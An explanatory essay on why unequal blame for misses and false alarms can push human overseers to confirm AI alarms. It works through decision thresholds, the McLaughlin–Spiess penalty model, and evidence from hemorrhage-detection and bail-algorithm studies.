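# Why asymmetric blame pushes human overseers to defer to AI alarms

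## Alarms, overseers and the two kinds of error

In human oversight of AI, a person watches an AI system's output and can step in when it is wrong. Often the system raises an alarm about a case, such as a possible brain bleed or a defendant who may reoffend, and the person decides whether to act on it. Catching the system's mistakes takes some willingness to disagree with it, and blame can reduce that willingness. If a doctor dismisses an alarm and the patient dies, the doctor may face a lawsuit. If the doctor acts on a false alarm, the result may be some unnecessary tests and no complaint. Researchers in law, economics, psychology and medicine disagree about how far this imbalance turns the human check into a formality.

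Suppose a patient comes to the emergency department after a fall, and a CT scan of the head goes both to a radiologist and to software trained to find bleeding inside the skull. The software flags the scan, but the radiologist finds a patch of calcium and sees no blood. The flag comes with little information that the radiologist could use to assess it. *Product Classification*, a register kept by the US device regulator, the FDA, defines software of this kind as a tool for sorting urgent scans that "does not provide information from the image analysis other than triage and notification". The radiologist must now either treat the patient as having a probable bleed or sign the scan off as clear.

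Disagreements like this are routine. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial detector on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva and kept its output from the radiologists, so they could see what each side concluded alone. The software flagged 101 scans that showed no bleed. Thickened membrane accounted for 35 of them and calcium deposits for 10. But the residents, the doctors in training who read the scans first, missed 12 of the 331 real bleeds, and the software had flagged six of those 12. If the residents correctly cleared all 101 of the wrongly flagged scans, then a flagged scan that looked clear to a resident was a real bleed in 6 cases out of 107, or just under 6%. (The residents raised only about eight false alarms of their own in the whole study, so the true figure can't be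 far off.)

An AI alarm is an output that marks a case as probably a threat and calls for action, and the overseer is the person who must confirm or dismiss it. A miss is a real threat on which nobody acts. A false alarm is an alarm about a case that is not a threat. An override is any decision that goes against the AI's recommendation, including dismissing an alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) concludes from this that someone who clicks "approve" on every output without real judgement is not an overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (European Commission, *Article 14*), but the EU has postponed the duties for many such systems to December 2027 (*Doctrine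 as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 cases, of which 200 are real threats. The base rate, or share of threats among all cases, is 2%. The system flags 180 of the threats (90%) and 980 of the 9,800 harmless cases (10%). Only 180 of its 1,160 alarms are real, so a flagged case has a 15.5% chance of being a threat. Most alarms are false even though the system's error rates are low, because harmless cases outnumber threats by 49 to 1.

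Commercial bleed detectors do better than this, partly because bleeds are more common among the patients they screen. Bleeds made up 15.4% of the Geneva scans, and 73% of the alarms were real. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that around 40 to 50% of alarms are false in unselected emergency patients.

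The overseer then examines each flagged case and judges it "threat" or "clear". Suppose these verdicts are right 80% of the time, for threats and harmless cases alike, and the overseer's errors are independent of the AI's. Of the 180 flagged threats, the overseer recognises 144 and wrongly clears 36. Of the 980 flagged harmless cases, the overseer clears 784 and wrongly judges 196 to be threats. The overseer therefore clears 820 flagged cases, of which 36 are threats, so a "clear" verdict lowers the probability of a threat from 15.5% to 4.4%. Among the 340 cases judged to be threats, the probability rises to 42%.

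### How sure the overseer has to be

Whether 4.4% is low enough to dismiss depends on what the two errors cost. Let acting on a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost 9. If the probability of a threat is p, acting costs 1 × (1 − p) on average, because the action is wasted whenever the case is harmless. Doing nothing costs 9 × p. The two are equal at

decision threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

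which here is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Above that probability the overseer should act, and below it the overseer should not. The rule has a long history in medicine, where *The threshold model revisited* credits its classic form to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating.

A flagged case that looks clear stands at 4.4%. Confirming the alarm costs 0.96 units on average and dismissing it costs 0.40, so the overseer should dismiss. Over all 1,160 alarms the policies compare like this:

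| What the overseer does | Misses | False alarms acted on | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows own reading | 36 | 196 | 520 |
| Confirms every alarm | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Dismisses every alarm | 180 | 0 | 1,620 |

Confirming every alarm does better than ignoring the AI and misses no threats among the flagged cases, but its loss is almost twice that of using the overseer's judgement. The unflagged cases don't affect the comparison. Only 20 of the 8,840 are threats, and even when the overseer sees a threat in one of them, the probability that it is real is only 0.9%, far too low to act on. Those 20 misses add 180 units of loss under every policy.

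The calculations leave out the time it takes to check an alarm, including one that the overseer correctly dismisses. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds on scans that one AI tool had wrongly flagged. The overseer spends this time whether they act on their own reading of the scan or confirm the alarm regardless, unless they stop reading the scans altogether.

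Whether the overseer should dismiss an alarm after a clear reading depends as much on the detector's quality as on the base rate. If the base rate rises from 2% to 5% and nothing else changes, a flagged case that looks clear has a 10.6% chance of being a threat, so the overseer should confirm the alarm. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three products on the same 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. For the weakest product, about 3 of the 108 flagged scans that the first reader would have called clear were real bleeds, assuming again that the reader clears the false alarms. For the best product, it was about 17 of 56, or 30%. With a threshold of 10%, a radiologist who sees nothing should dismiss the weakest product's alarm and act on the best one's. An overseer who confirms an alarm despite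 a clear reading is therefore not necessarily wrong. Deference here means confirming an alarm even though one's own evidence and the real consequences of each kind of error favour dismissing it.

### Caution and lost independence

An overseer who confirms many alarms may simply be cautious. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and machines tell signals from noise, separates two quantities that a count of confirmations combines. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell threats from harmless cases. The response criterion is how much evidence the overseer wants before acting. An overseer can change the criterion without any change in sensitivity.

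Real readings come in degrees, so suppose the overseer's 80% accuracy comes from a graded impression that follows the usual bell curves, one for threats and one for false alarms, with the cutoff halfway between them. A more cautious overseer who is equally good at telling the two apart lowers the cutoff until they act on 95% of the flagged threats. Misses fall from 36 to 9, while the false alarms acted on rise from 196 to about 475. The total loss is about 556 units, far closer to the first overseer's 520 than to the 980 from acting on every alarm. The second overseer is too cautious, behaving as if a miss were as bad as about 21 false alarms instead of nine, but still dismisses more than half of the false alarms.

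Independence is the degree to which the overseer's own evidence can change the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of something close to this. They calculate the share of uncertainty about the final action, measured as entropy, that remains once everything the machine computed is known. The share is 1 if the machine's output has no effect on the action and 0 if it fully determines the action. In the running example, if the overseer acts only on flagged cases, following their own reading scores about 0.47 and following the cautious policy scores about 0.33. Confirming every alarm scores exactly 0, even if the overseer examines each case carefully first.

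The measure shows whether the human makes a difference but not whether that difference is good, so the error counts are needed as well. An overseer who tossed a coin at every alarm would score about 0.36, slightly more than the cautious overseer, but would add only noise.

Some shifts towards acting are justified. In Douer and Meyer's analysis, a rational overseer should demand less evidence of their own after an alarm than after silence, and the better the machine, the larger this difference should be. In the running example, a reading of "threat" with no AI would mean a real threat in only 160 of 2,120 cases (7.5%), so the overseer should not act. After an alarm, the same reading means a real threat in 42% of cases. The threshold for acting is 10% in both situations, but the alarm has supplied some of the evidence, so the overseer needs less from elsewhere to reach the threshold.

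How much caution is worthwhile can be calculated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides a clear example, though its overseers were language models checking other models' work. When the checkers also saw a detailed record of how the work had been done, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. If half the work is flawed, that trade is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

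### Blame and automation bias

If an overseer confirms all 1,160 alarms, the best-known explanation is automation bias, in which the overseer accepts the machine's output because they trust it too much or do not check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In a randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

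Overseers who do not overtrust an alarm may still defer to it because they fear blame. In the interview study *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a family doctor imagined a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient and concludes that there is no acute danger, but the patient later dies. "Now my artificial intelligence identified this as a concern", the doctor said, and wondered about liability. The doctor in this scenario has checked the warning and disagrees with it, but fears the record that the disagreement leaves. The fear may have some basis, since participants in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* judged a doctor more favourably for accepting AI advice that matched standard care.

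In the running example, an overseer with automation bias has the wrong probability in mind. Perhaps they never looked at the case and are still at 15.5%, or they looked but gave the AI so much credit that their own clear reading hardly counted. Either way, they confirm because they believe the probability is above 10%. The frightened overseer correctly believes it is 4.4% but confirms anyway, because the personal consequences of a miss have pushed their private threshold below 4.4%. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a formal model in which a recommendation can change both what the decision-maker believes and the threshold they apply. The threshold can change because an error made against the recommendation carries an extra penalty. Douer and Meyer's model assumes that a recommendation does not change the threshold.

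Blame for the two errors is fair when it is proportional to the harm each one does. If a miss does nine times as much damage as a false alarm, an overseer who is blamed nine times as heavily for a miss has the right incentives. Blame is asymmetric when the overseer is blamed more heavily for a miss, relative to a false alarm, than the difference in harm justifies.

An outside observer can see that an overseer confirmed an alarm, but not whether the overseer overrated the AI or feared blame for a miss. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that even automation bias alone is hard to prove in a given case, since for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. One could investigate the cause by asking overseers, before they act, how likely they think the alarm is to be correct, or by changing the consequences of a miss while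 leaving the AI as it is, but ordinary case files contain neither kind of evidence. The two causes also need different remedies. The AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias it mentions. Awareness may help someone who overrates the AI, but it does little for a doctor who already knows that the alarm is probably false and worries about being sued.

The two probably reinforce each other. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people rely on machines to save time and avoid risk as well as out of trust. An overseer who is going to confirm the alarm anyway has little reason to look hard at the scan. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* suggests that worry about defending a decision may increase deference to automated outputs, though it notes that direct evidence from psychiatry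 is limited.

There is disagreement about how overseers respond to this pressure. On one view, they confirm alarms regardless of their own evidence, because unequal blame makes confirming the safe choice for them. Others reply that deferring to the alarm is usually correct, because a miss can do so much more harm than a false alarm that even weak evidence of a threat justifies acting. Still others expect overseers to resist alarms however blame is assigned, because people distrust machines they have seen fail and judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than harm they allow.

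## The case that unequal blame makes overseers defer

An overseer can be honest, skilled and well informed about the AI and still confirm alarms they believe to be false. McLaughlin and Spiess show how this can happen in a model where the overseer shares everyone else's goals but faces one extra penalty. The model can also be used to calculate how large the penalty must be before the overseer's own judgement stops affecting the decision.

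### How a penalty lowers the threshold

In the model, a designer first chooses the rule by which an algorithm makes recommendations. When a case arrives, the algorithm and the decision-maker each have information that the other lacks. In a court case, the algorithm might use patterns from a large database of past defendants, while the judge has seen how this defendant answered questions. The decision-maker sees the recommendation and chooses between a "safe" action and a "risky" one. For a judge, jailing the defendant is safe and releasing them is risky. An AI alarm is a recommendation to take the safe action, so an overseer who dismisses the alarm takes the risky one.

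McLaughlin and Spiess then write down two sets of losses. The first is the real harm that each error does, which the designer wants to minimise. The second is what the decision-maker expects to suffer. The two are identical except when the decision-maker goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, which costs the decision-maker something extra. If Δ stands for the extra penalty and the other costs are those of the running example, the losses after an alarm are:

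| Overseer's decision | Truth | Real cost | Cost to the overseer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms | Threat | 0 | 0 |
| Confirms | No threat | 1 | 1 |
| Dismisses | Threat | 9 | 9 + Δ |
| Dismisses | No threat | 0 | 0 |

The main reason they give for the extra penalty is that bad outcomes lead to audits and lawsuits, and an error looks worse to an auditor if the decision-maker went against advice. A manager whose new employee performs badly can more easily explain the hire if all the test results were good than if an algorithm advised against it.

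The model also allows for the opposite penalty, for acting when the algorithm recommended leaving the case alone. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that this one is often smaller. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may hear from an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. (In the running example it makes no difference, because the overseer has no reason to act on an unflagged case anyway.)

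The penalty makes a miss more expensive for the overseer, so it joins the cost of a miss in the formula for the decision threshold:

threshold after an alarm = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss + Δ)

A larger Δ means a lower threshold, while the overseer's estimate of the probability stays the same.

With a penalty of 18 units, an overseer who dismisses an alarm and misses a threat loses 27 units, although the real harm is 9. The threshold falls from 10% to 1 ÷ 28, or 3.6%, which is below the 4.4% chance that a flagged case that looks clear is a threat. The overseer's average loss is now 1.19 units for dismissing such a case and 0.96 for confirming it, so the overseer confirms. They already confirmed the cases that looked like threats, so they now confirm all 1,160 alarms.

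Deferring eliminates the 36 misses, but the overseer now treats 784 more harmless cases as threats, so the real harm rises by 460 units, from 520 to 980. Deferring is still the better choice from the overseer's own point of view. To them, following their own reading counts as 36 × 27 + 196 = 1,168 units, which is 188 more than deferring.

The AI is still worth having in this example. Without it, the overseer should never act, because even when they read a case as a threat, the probability that it is one is below 10%. The 200 missed threats would then total 1,800 units. With the AI, the total falls to 700 if the overseer follows their own reading, including the 20 threats that the AI fails to flag, and to 1,160 if the overseer defers. Deference therefore loses a little over 40% of the reduction the AI could have provided.

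McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. This happens when the human has much better information than the machine, but the penalty is large enough to make them follow it anyway. If the overseer's readings were right 95% of the time, losses would be 580 units working alone and 310 working with the AI. If the same overseer confirmed every alarm, losses would again be 1,160, twice as much as with no AI.

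### Where the overseer's evidence stops mattering

Now suppose the penalty starts at zero and slowly grows. At first the overseer's behaviour doesn't change at all. The threshold drops below 10%, but it's still above 4.4%, so the overseer goes on dismissing the same 820 alarms. Dismissing them avoids 784 false alarms at a cost of 36 misses, so the overseer is indifferent when

36 × (9 + Δ) = 784

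which gives a penalty of about 12.8. Just below that, the overseer's reading decides the outcome of every alarm. Just above it, the reading decides nothing. On Douer and Meyer's measure of independence, the score drops from 0.47 to 0 in one step. An organisation could therefore raise the stakes for its overseers several times without seeing any effect, and then lose the human check after one more small increase.

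McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the penalty from psychology, with no auditor or court involved. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people make risky choices, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the reference point is the AI's recommended action, a miss after a dismissed alarm counts as a loss, because following the AI would have avoided it. An overseer who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains behaves as if Δ were 9. That lowers the threshold to 5.3%, but the overseer would confirm everything only if the factor were above 2.4. In this example, ordinary loss aversion might bring an overseer close to that point, and fairly mild institutional blame would then be enough to make them defer every time.

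The switching point depends heavily on how good the overseer is. With the same AI and the same real costs:

| Overseer's accuracy | Chance of a threat after a "clear" reading | Penalty above which the overseer confirms every alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 7.3% | 3.7 |
| 80% | 4.4% | 12.8 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 40 |
| 95% | 1.0% | 94 |

An overseer with weak evidence defers to the alarm under slight pressure, while one who is nearly always right keeps using their own judgement even when the penalty for a miss is ten times the real harm. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude more generally that the penalty distorts hard, noisy decisions the most and that someone who is certain of the answer can ignore it. This limits the damage somewhat, because the overseers who defer first are those whose judgement was worth least, though the 80% overseer in the example was still saving 460 units.

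The sudden switch is partly a product of the simple example, in which every reading is either "threat" or "clear" and all clear readings are equally convincing. If the overseer instead has a graded impression, following the bell curves described earlier, some flagged cases look slightly doubtful and others look obviously harmless. As the penalty grows, the overseer stops dismissing the doubtful ones first. The two kinds of overseer respond like this:

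| Extra penalty | Alarms dismissed, two-valued readings | Real cost | Alarms dismissed, graded readings | Real cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 820 | 520 | 715 | 494 |
| 10 | 820 | 520 | 539 | 543 |
| 18 | 0 | 980 | 454 | 592 |
| 100 | 0 | 980 | 171 | 817 |

With a penalty of 18, the overseer with graded impressions still dismisses 454 alarms, and the real cost is 592 instead of 980. Even a penalty of 100 leaves some dismissals. But for this overseer, any penalty does some harm. A penalty of 10 adds 49 units of cost, though it has no effect when readings are two-valued.

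McLaughlin and Spiess's worked example uses graded evidence. The human's signal can take any value between 0 and 1, and the cutoff for dismissing an alarm falls smoothly towards zero as the penalty grows. Their general result covers both graded and coarse evidence. For a fixed algorithm, a larger penalty never makes people follow the recommendation less, and as the penalty grows without limit, people go against the recommendation only when they are sure. Unequal blame therefore removes *all* independence only when the overseer's evidence is coarse or the penalty is enormous. A bank clerk who can only check whether a name and date of birth match a list has coarse evidence, whereas a radiologist looking at a scan can have many degrees of doubt.

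### Effort

So far the overseer has read every case before confirming it. Reading takes effort, and it helps the overseer only if it can change the decision. Measured in real costs, reading all 1,160 flagged cases saves 460 units compared with confirming them unread, or 0.40 per alarm. For an overseer who faces a penalty of 10, it saves 100 units, or 0.09 per alarm, and at a penalty of 12.8 it saves nothing.

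An overseer may therefore stop reading cases at a much lower penalty than it would take to make them ignore what they read. If reading a case takes effort worth 0.2 units, the overseer stops once the penalty passes about 6.3, roughly half the earlier figure. Reading would still be worthwhile for everyone else, since its benefit is twice the effort.

This calculation combines McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty with a result that other researchers have proved without assuming unequal blame. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone, with a reward for being right and a penalty for being wrong. Solving the problem takes effort, and a rational person may accept the AI's answer even when they know their own would be more accurate, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. In Dell'Acqua's formal model, from *Falling Asleep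 at the Wheel*, people put in less effort as the AI gets better.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a related problem for employers, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. In the version that *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on, a worker chooses how much effort to spend checking an AI's output, and more effort gives a better chance of catching any error. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. If the AI's errors fall from one case in 10 to one in 1,000, the bonus has to be a hundred times larger to get the same effort. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, some organisations may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

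In the running example, 84% of alarms are false, so an attentive overseer would constantly find errors to correct. Effort collapses there because of blame, not because errors are rare. Where most alarms are real, as with the commercial bleed detector in Geneva, blame and the rarity of errors could both reduce effort.

An overseer who has stopped reading flagged cases no longer has a clear reading to go against. They know only that any flagged case has a 15.5% chance of being a threat. Confirming is correct at that probability, so the harm came from the earlier decision not to look.

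### Records

Even when overseers are right to dismiss an alarm, they may have to write an explanation, get a second signature or wait for a supervisor. McLaughlin and Spiess consider this in an extension of their model, which adds a fixed cost to any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong. In the running example, dismissing a flagged case that looks clear costs the overseer only 0.56 units less than confirming it. If the paperwork adds more than that, a little over half the cost of a false alarm, the overseer will confirm every alarm. If it adds more than the full cost of a false alarm, the overseer will confirm even alarms they know to be false.

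The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) may work this way. It uses fixed rules, not a trained model, to recommend people for immigration enforcement action, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. In August 2025 a campaign group complained about the tool to the UK's data protection regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, caseworkers have to give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

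The Home Office describes the same tool differently. In a freedom of information case settled by the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't start any action by itself, because a caseworker still has to enter it in another system. Both accounts could be accurate, since the department can encourage staff to reject bad recommendations even if the software makes rejecting them more work.

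A required explanation also leaves a record that can be used against a caseworker who rejects a recommendation. If something goes wrong, an investigator can compare the caseworker's signed reason with what happened, whereas a caseworker who accepted a bad recommendation has left no written reason to examine. In healthcare, *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that following the machine's recommendation "appears to be a safer option for minimizing one's liability". The paper analyzes legal incentives and doesn't measure how doctors behave. In the model, a burden on dismissing provably lowers the threshold. It is a conjecture that the records overseers actually have to keep are burdensome enough to change their decisions.

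### Hidden false alarms

People can only blame an overseer for errors that come to light, and acting on an alarm often prevents anyone from learning that it was false. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the error is visible, but if the judge jails a defendant who would have come back to court and committed no crime, it stays hidden. In the running example, with jailing as the action, a judge who follows their own reading makes 36 visible errors among the flagged defendants. Jailing all 1,160 produces no visible errors, although it does almost twice as much harm.

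McLaughlin and Spiess mention this as one reason to expect the penalty to be unequal, but they don't derive it, and it isn't true everywhere. In much of medicine, doctors find out whether an alarm was false by acting on it. A biopsy shows whether the patient had a tumour, but if the doctor sends the patient home instead, their condition remains unknown, at least for a while.

De Véricourt and Gurkan, in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study this medical kind of case. Their decision-maker supervises a machine over a long series of cases, acts when the combined evidence is strong enough, and learns the truth only after acting. They find that this person often never works out whether the machine is better than they are. When threats are rare, a decision-maker with a better machine never becomes sure that it's better, and keeps overruling it from time to time. When threats are common, a decision-maker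 with a *worse* machine may end up convinced that the machine is better than they are.

The doubt never ends because trust rises and falls in a cycle. When the decision-maker trusts the machine, they act only on its alarms, so they learn of its false alarms but not of the harmless cases it rightly left alone. If threats are rare, the false alarms accumulate and trust falls. The decision-maker then goes back to acting on their own suspicions, which also tests the machine on cases where it raised no alarm. A better machine does well in these tests, trust recovers, and the cycle starts again. If the better machine is right 90% of the time and the worse one would be right 70% of the time, the doubt never ends as long as fewer than about a third of cases are threats.

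The decision-makers in this model don't worry about blame, so the model neither supports nor refutes the claim that blame causes deference. It does show that the effect of missing feedback depends on which action produces the feedback. The argument that hidden false alarms protect overseers who confirm every alarm applies well to detention and hiring, where acting on the alarm prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. It applies poorly to biopsies and head scans, because a hospital can count the patients whose tests found nothing.

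### Why designers may add more alarms

How readily an AI system should raise an alarm depends on what the overseer will do with it. Suppose the overseer checks each flagged case, follows their own reading, and is right 80% of the time. They will dismiss four-fifths of the false alarms, so the system should flag any case with more than a 2.7% chance of being a threat. If the overseer will confirm every alarm, raising one amounts to making the decision, and the system should flag only cases above 10%.

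McLaughlin and Spiess prove a general result in the same direction. Under some regularity conditions, and for small penalties, a designer who cares only about real harm should make the AI recommend the safe action *less* often when people are afraid to go against it. (They also suggest that the algorithm could withhold its recommendation in borderline cases.)

Real designers may do the opposite, for two reasons. First, they may not know that overseers are deferring. A company that expects its customers' staff to filter the alarms will choose something like the 2.7% setting, and overseers who defer will confirm the false alarms. Second, blame may be unequal for designers as well. The developer alone is responsible when the AI misses a real threat, but it can blame the human who confirms a false alarm. A developer that faced its own penalty of 18 for each missed threat, and dealt with an overseer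 who confirmed everything, would flag every case above 3.6%. This part of the argument is conjecture, since the designer in McLaughlin and Spiess's model faces no liability.

However, more sensitive alarms lead to more deference only if blame also increases, because a clear reading is more reassuring when the system flags less suspicious cases. Suppose the designer made the AI in the running example more sensitive, so that it flagged 15% of harmless cases and, if its scores also follow bell curves, about 94% of threats. A flagged case that looked clear would then have only a 3.1% chance of being a threat. That is below the 3.6% threshold of an overseer with a penalty of 18, so they would start dismissing alarms again. The penalty would have to rise to about 22 to stop them.

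### What the argument assumes

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the penalty exists and work out what follows. They cite research on bail in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks, but they don't estimate the penalty's size, and the 18 in the running example is an illustration. The threshold depends more on how unequal the blame is than on how severe it is. If the overseer were also penalized 2 extra units for each false alarm they acted on, the threshold would go back to 10% even with a penalty of 18 for misses.

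The blame also has to reach the person who made the decision. If investigators trace only half of all misses back to the overseer, a penalty of 18 works like a penalty of 9, and the overseer in the example goes on dismissing alarms that look false. This may weaken the effect in large organisations, where several people handle each case. But an overseer may overestimate the chance that a miss will be traced back to them, and the threshold depends on the overseer's own estimate.

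The argument also assumes that overseers know how accurate the AI's alarms are. An overseer who has seen many false alarms might believe that only 5% of alarms are real, when the true figure is 15.5%. After a clear reading, this overseer would put the chance of a threat at 1.3%, below the 3.6% threshold, and would dismiss the alarm despite the penalty.

Finally, the model assumes that the overseer would weigh the two errors correctly without a penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if this is wrong, the penalty may improve decisions. An overseer who thinks a miss costs 3 units, when it really costs 9, will act only when the chance of a threat is above 25%. A penalty of 6 would lower that threshold to the correct 10%.

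## The case for yielding to alarms when misses cost more

Confirming every alarm makes outcomes worse in the running example because a miss does only nine times as much harm as a false alarm. For a brain bleed or a bomb, the true ratio may be much higher. If it is high enough, even an overseer who fears no blame should confirm every alarm, including the ones that look false.

Suppose a miss costs 30 units and nothing else changes. An overseer who follows their own reading still misses 36 threats and acts on 196 false alarms, for a total cost of 36 × 30 + 196 = 1,276 units. Confirming every alarm still costs 980. The decision threshold falls to 1 ÷ 31, or 3.2%, but a flagged case that looks clear still has a 4.4% chance of being a threat, so confirming it has the lower expected cost.

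The break-even point comes from the same equation as the switching point for blame, except that the whole penalty for a miss is now real harm. Compared with confirming every alarm, dismissing those that look false spares 784 harmless cases but misses 36 threats, so the two policies are equally harmful when each miss does 784 ÷ 36, or about 21.8, units of harm. The figure is again higher for more accurate overseers. An overseer who confirms every alarm because a miss does 30 units of harm behaves exactly like one who does so because a miss does 9 units of harm and brings 21 units of blame, but only the second is deferring.

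Confirming every alarm is right only when the overseer's evidence is coarse. If the overseer has graded impressions that follow the same bell curves as before, the best policy at a miss cost of 30 is to dismiss the roughly 430 alarms that look most obviously false. The total cost is then about 730 units, compared with 980 for confirming every alarm. Costly misses justify a lower threshold for confirming alarms, but such an overseer should still use the evidence.

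### Blame as a correction

Economists who study liability usually worry about too little caution. An overseer who dismisses a true alarm doesn't suffer the brain bleed, so without some penalty they may not take the risk seriously enough. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. Someone spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. A person who pays nothing for accidents will minimise x alone and take no care. Under strict liability they must pay h whenever they cause an accident, so their expected cost becomes x + p(x)h and they choose the level of care that is best for society.

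Acting on an alarm is a form of care, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose a miss does 30 units of harm, but without a penalty the overseer would feel only 9 of them. The overseer then follows their own reading, and the actual harm totals 1,276 units. A penalty of 18 raises what they feel to 27, which is above the break-even point, so they confirm every alarm and the total falls to 980. In the case where a miss did only 9 units of harm, the same penalty raised the total from 520 to 980. To tell whether blame is asymmetric, one therefore has to know the size of the penalty, how much harm a miss does, and how much of that harm the overseer would feel without the penalty.

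A penalty may also have to exceed the harm from a miss, because many misses are never penalized. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, notes that liability gives weaker incentives when injurers might escape suit. If only half of all misses lead to a claim, each claim has to cost twice the harm.

Most accident law, however, uses a negligence rule, under which people pay only if they took less care than the courts require. If courts set that standard correctly, people meet it and owe nothing. A radiologist who rightly dismissed an alarm at 4.4%, when a miss costs 9, would not be liable even if the patient had a bleed. Under a negligence rule, then, legal liability can cause deference only if courts make mistakes or overseers expect them to.

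Shavell's analysis suggests that courts might give a radiologist's dismissal of an alarm more weight than it deserves. Courts can't set a standard for behaviour they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. It is similarly hard to establish afterwards how carefully the radiologist looked at a scan, but easy to establish that they dismissed the alarm.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

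The case for yielding is stronger if overseers are less accurate than they believe. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm used a simple points system, based on facts such as age and prior arrests, to score each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. The alarm was a recommendation to detain, which the algorithm gave to the roughly 16% of defendants with a new-arrest score of 6. Judges could override it for any reason.

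The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one, so any pressure they felt did not make them confirm every alarm.

A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct even if they are excellent at telling risky defendants from safe ones. To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.

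The researchers also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to 100% release to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including those whom other judges had detained.

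By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The 90% figure has a standard error of about six points, and most judges still did worse when the researchers changed the statistical method, the definition of misconduct or the group of defendants. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random choice, but this estimate is much less certain because its standard error is 14 points and the share drops to 20% if only missed court dates count as misconduct.

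The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, so neither override rates nor seniority would identify them. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

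These results are a good reason to trust the algorithm's ranking of defendants over most judges' rankings, but they don't show that judges should have confirmed the alarms. Of the defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain, 29% missed court or were arrested again. If that is the risk, detaining them all is worthwhile only if misconduct does at least about two and a half times as much harm as a needless detention.

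The researchers' own cost estimates suggest that it does less harm. They calculate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits. That comes to roughly $9,000 per offence and $30,000 per detention. On those figures, it would be cheaper to release even a defendant who was certain to offend. (The estimate for offences is deliberately low. For crimes against people, for example, it uses the cost of an assault, not a murder.)

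### Later evidence on overrides

Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but its data end in 2020. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the study's sample of 62 judges is small.

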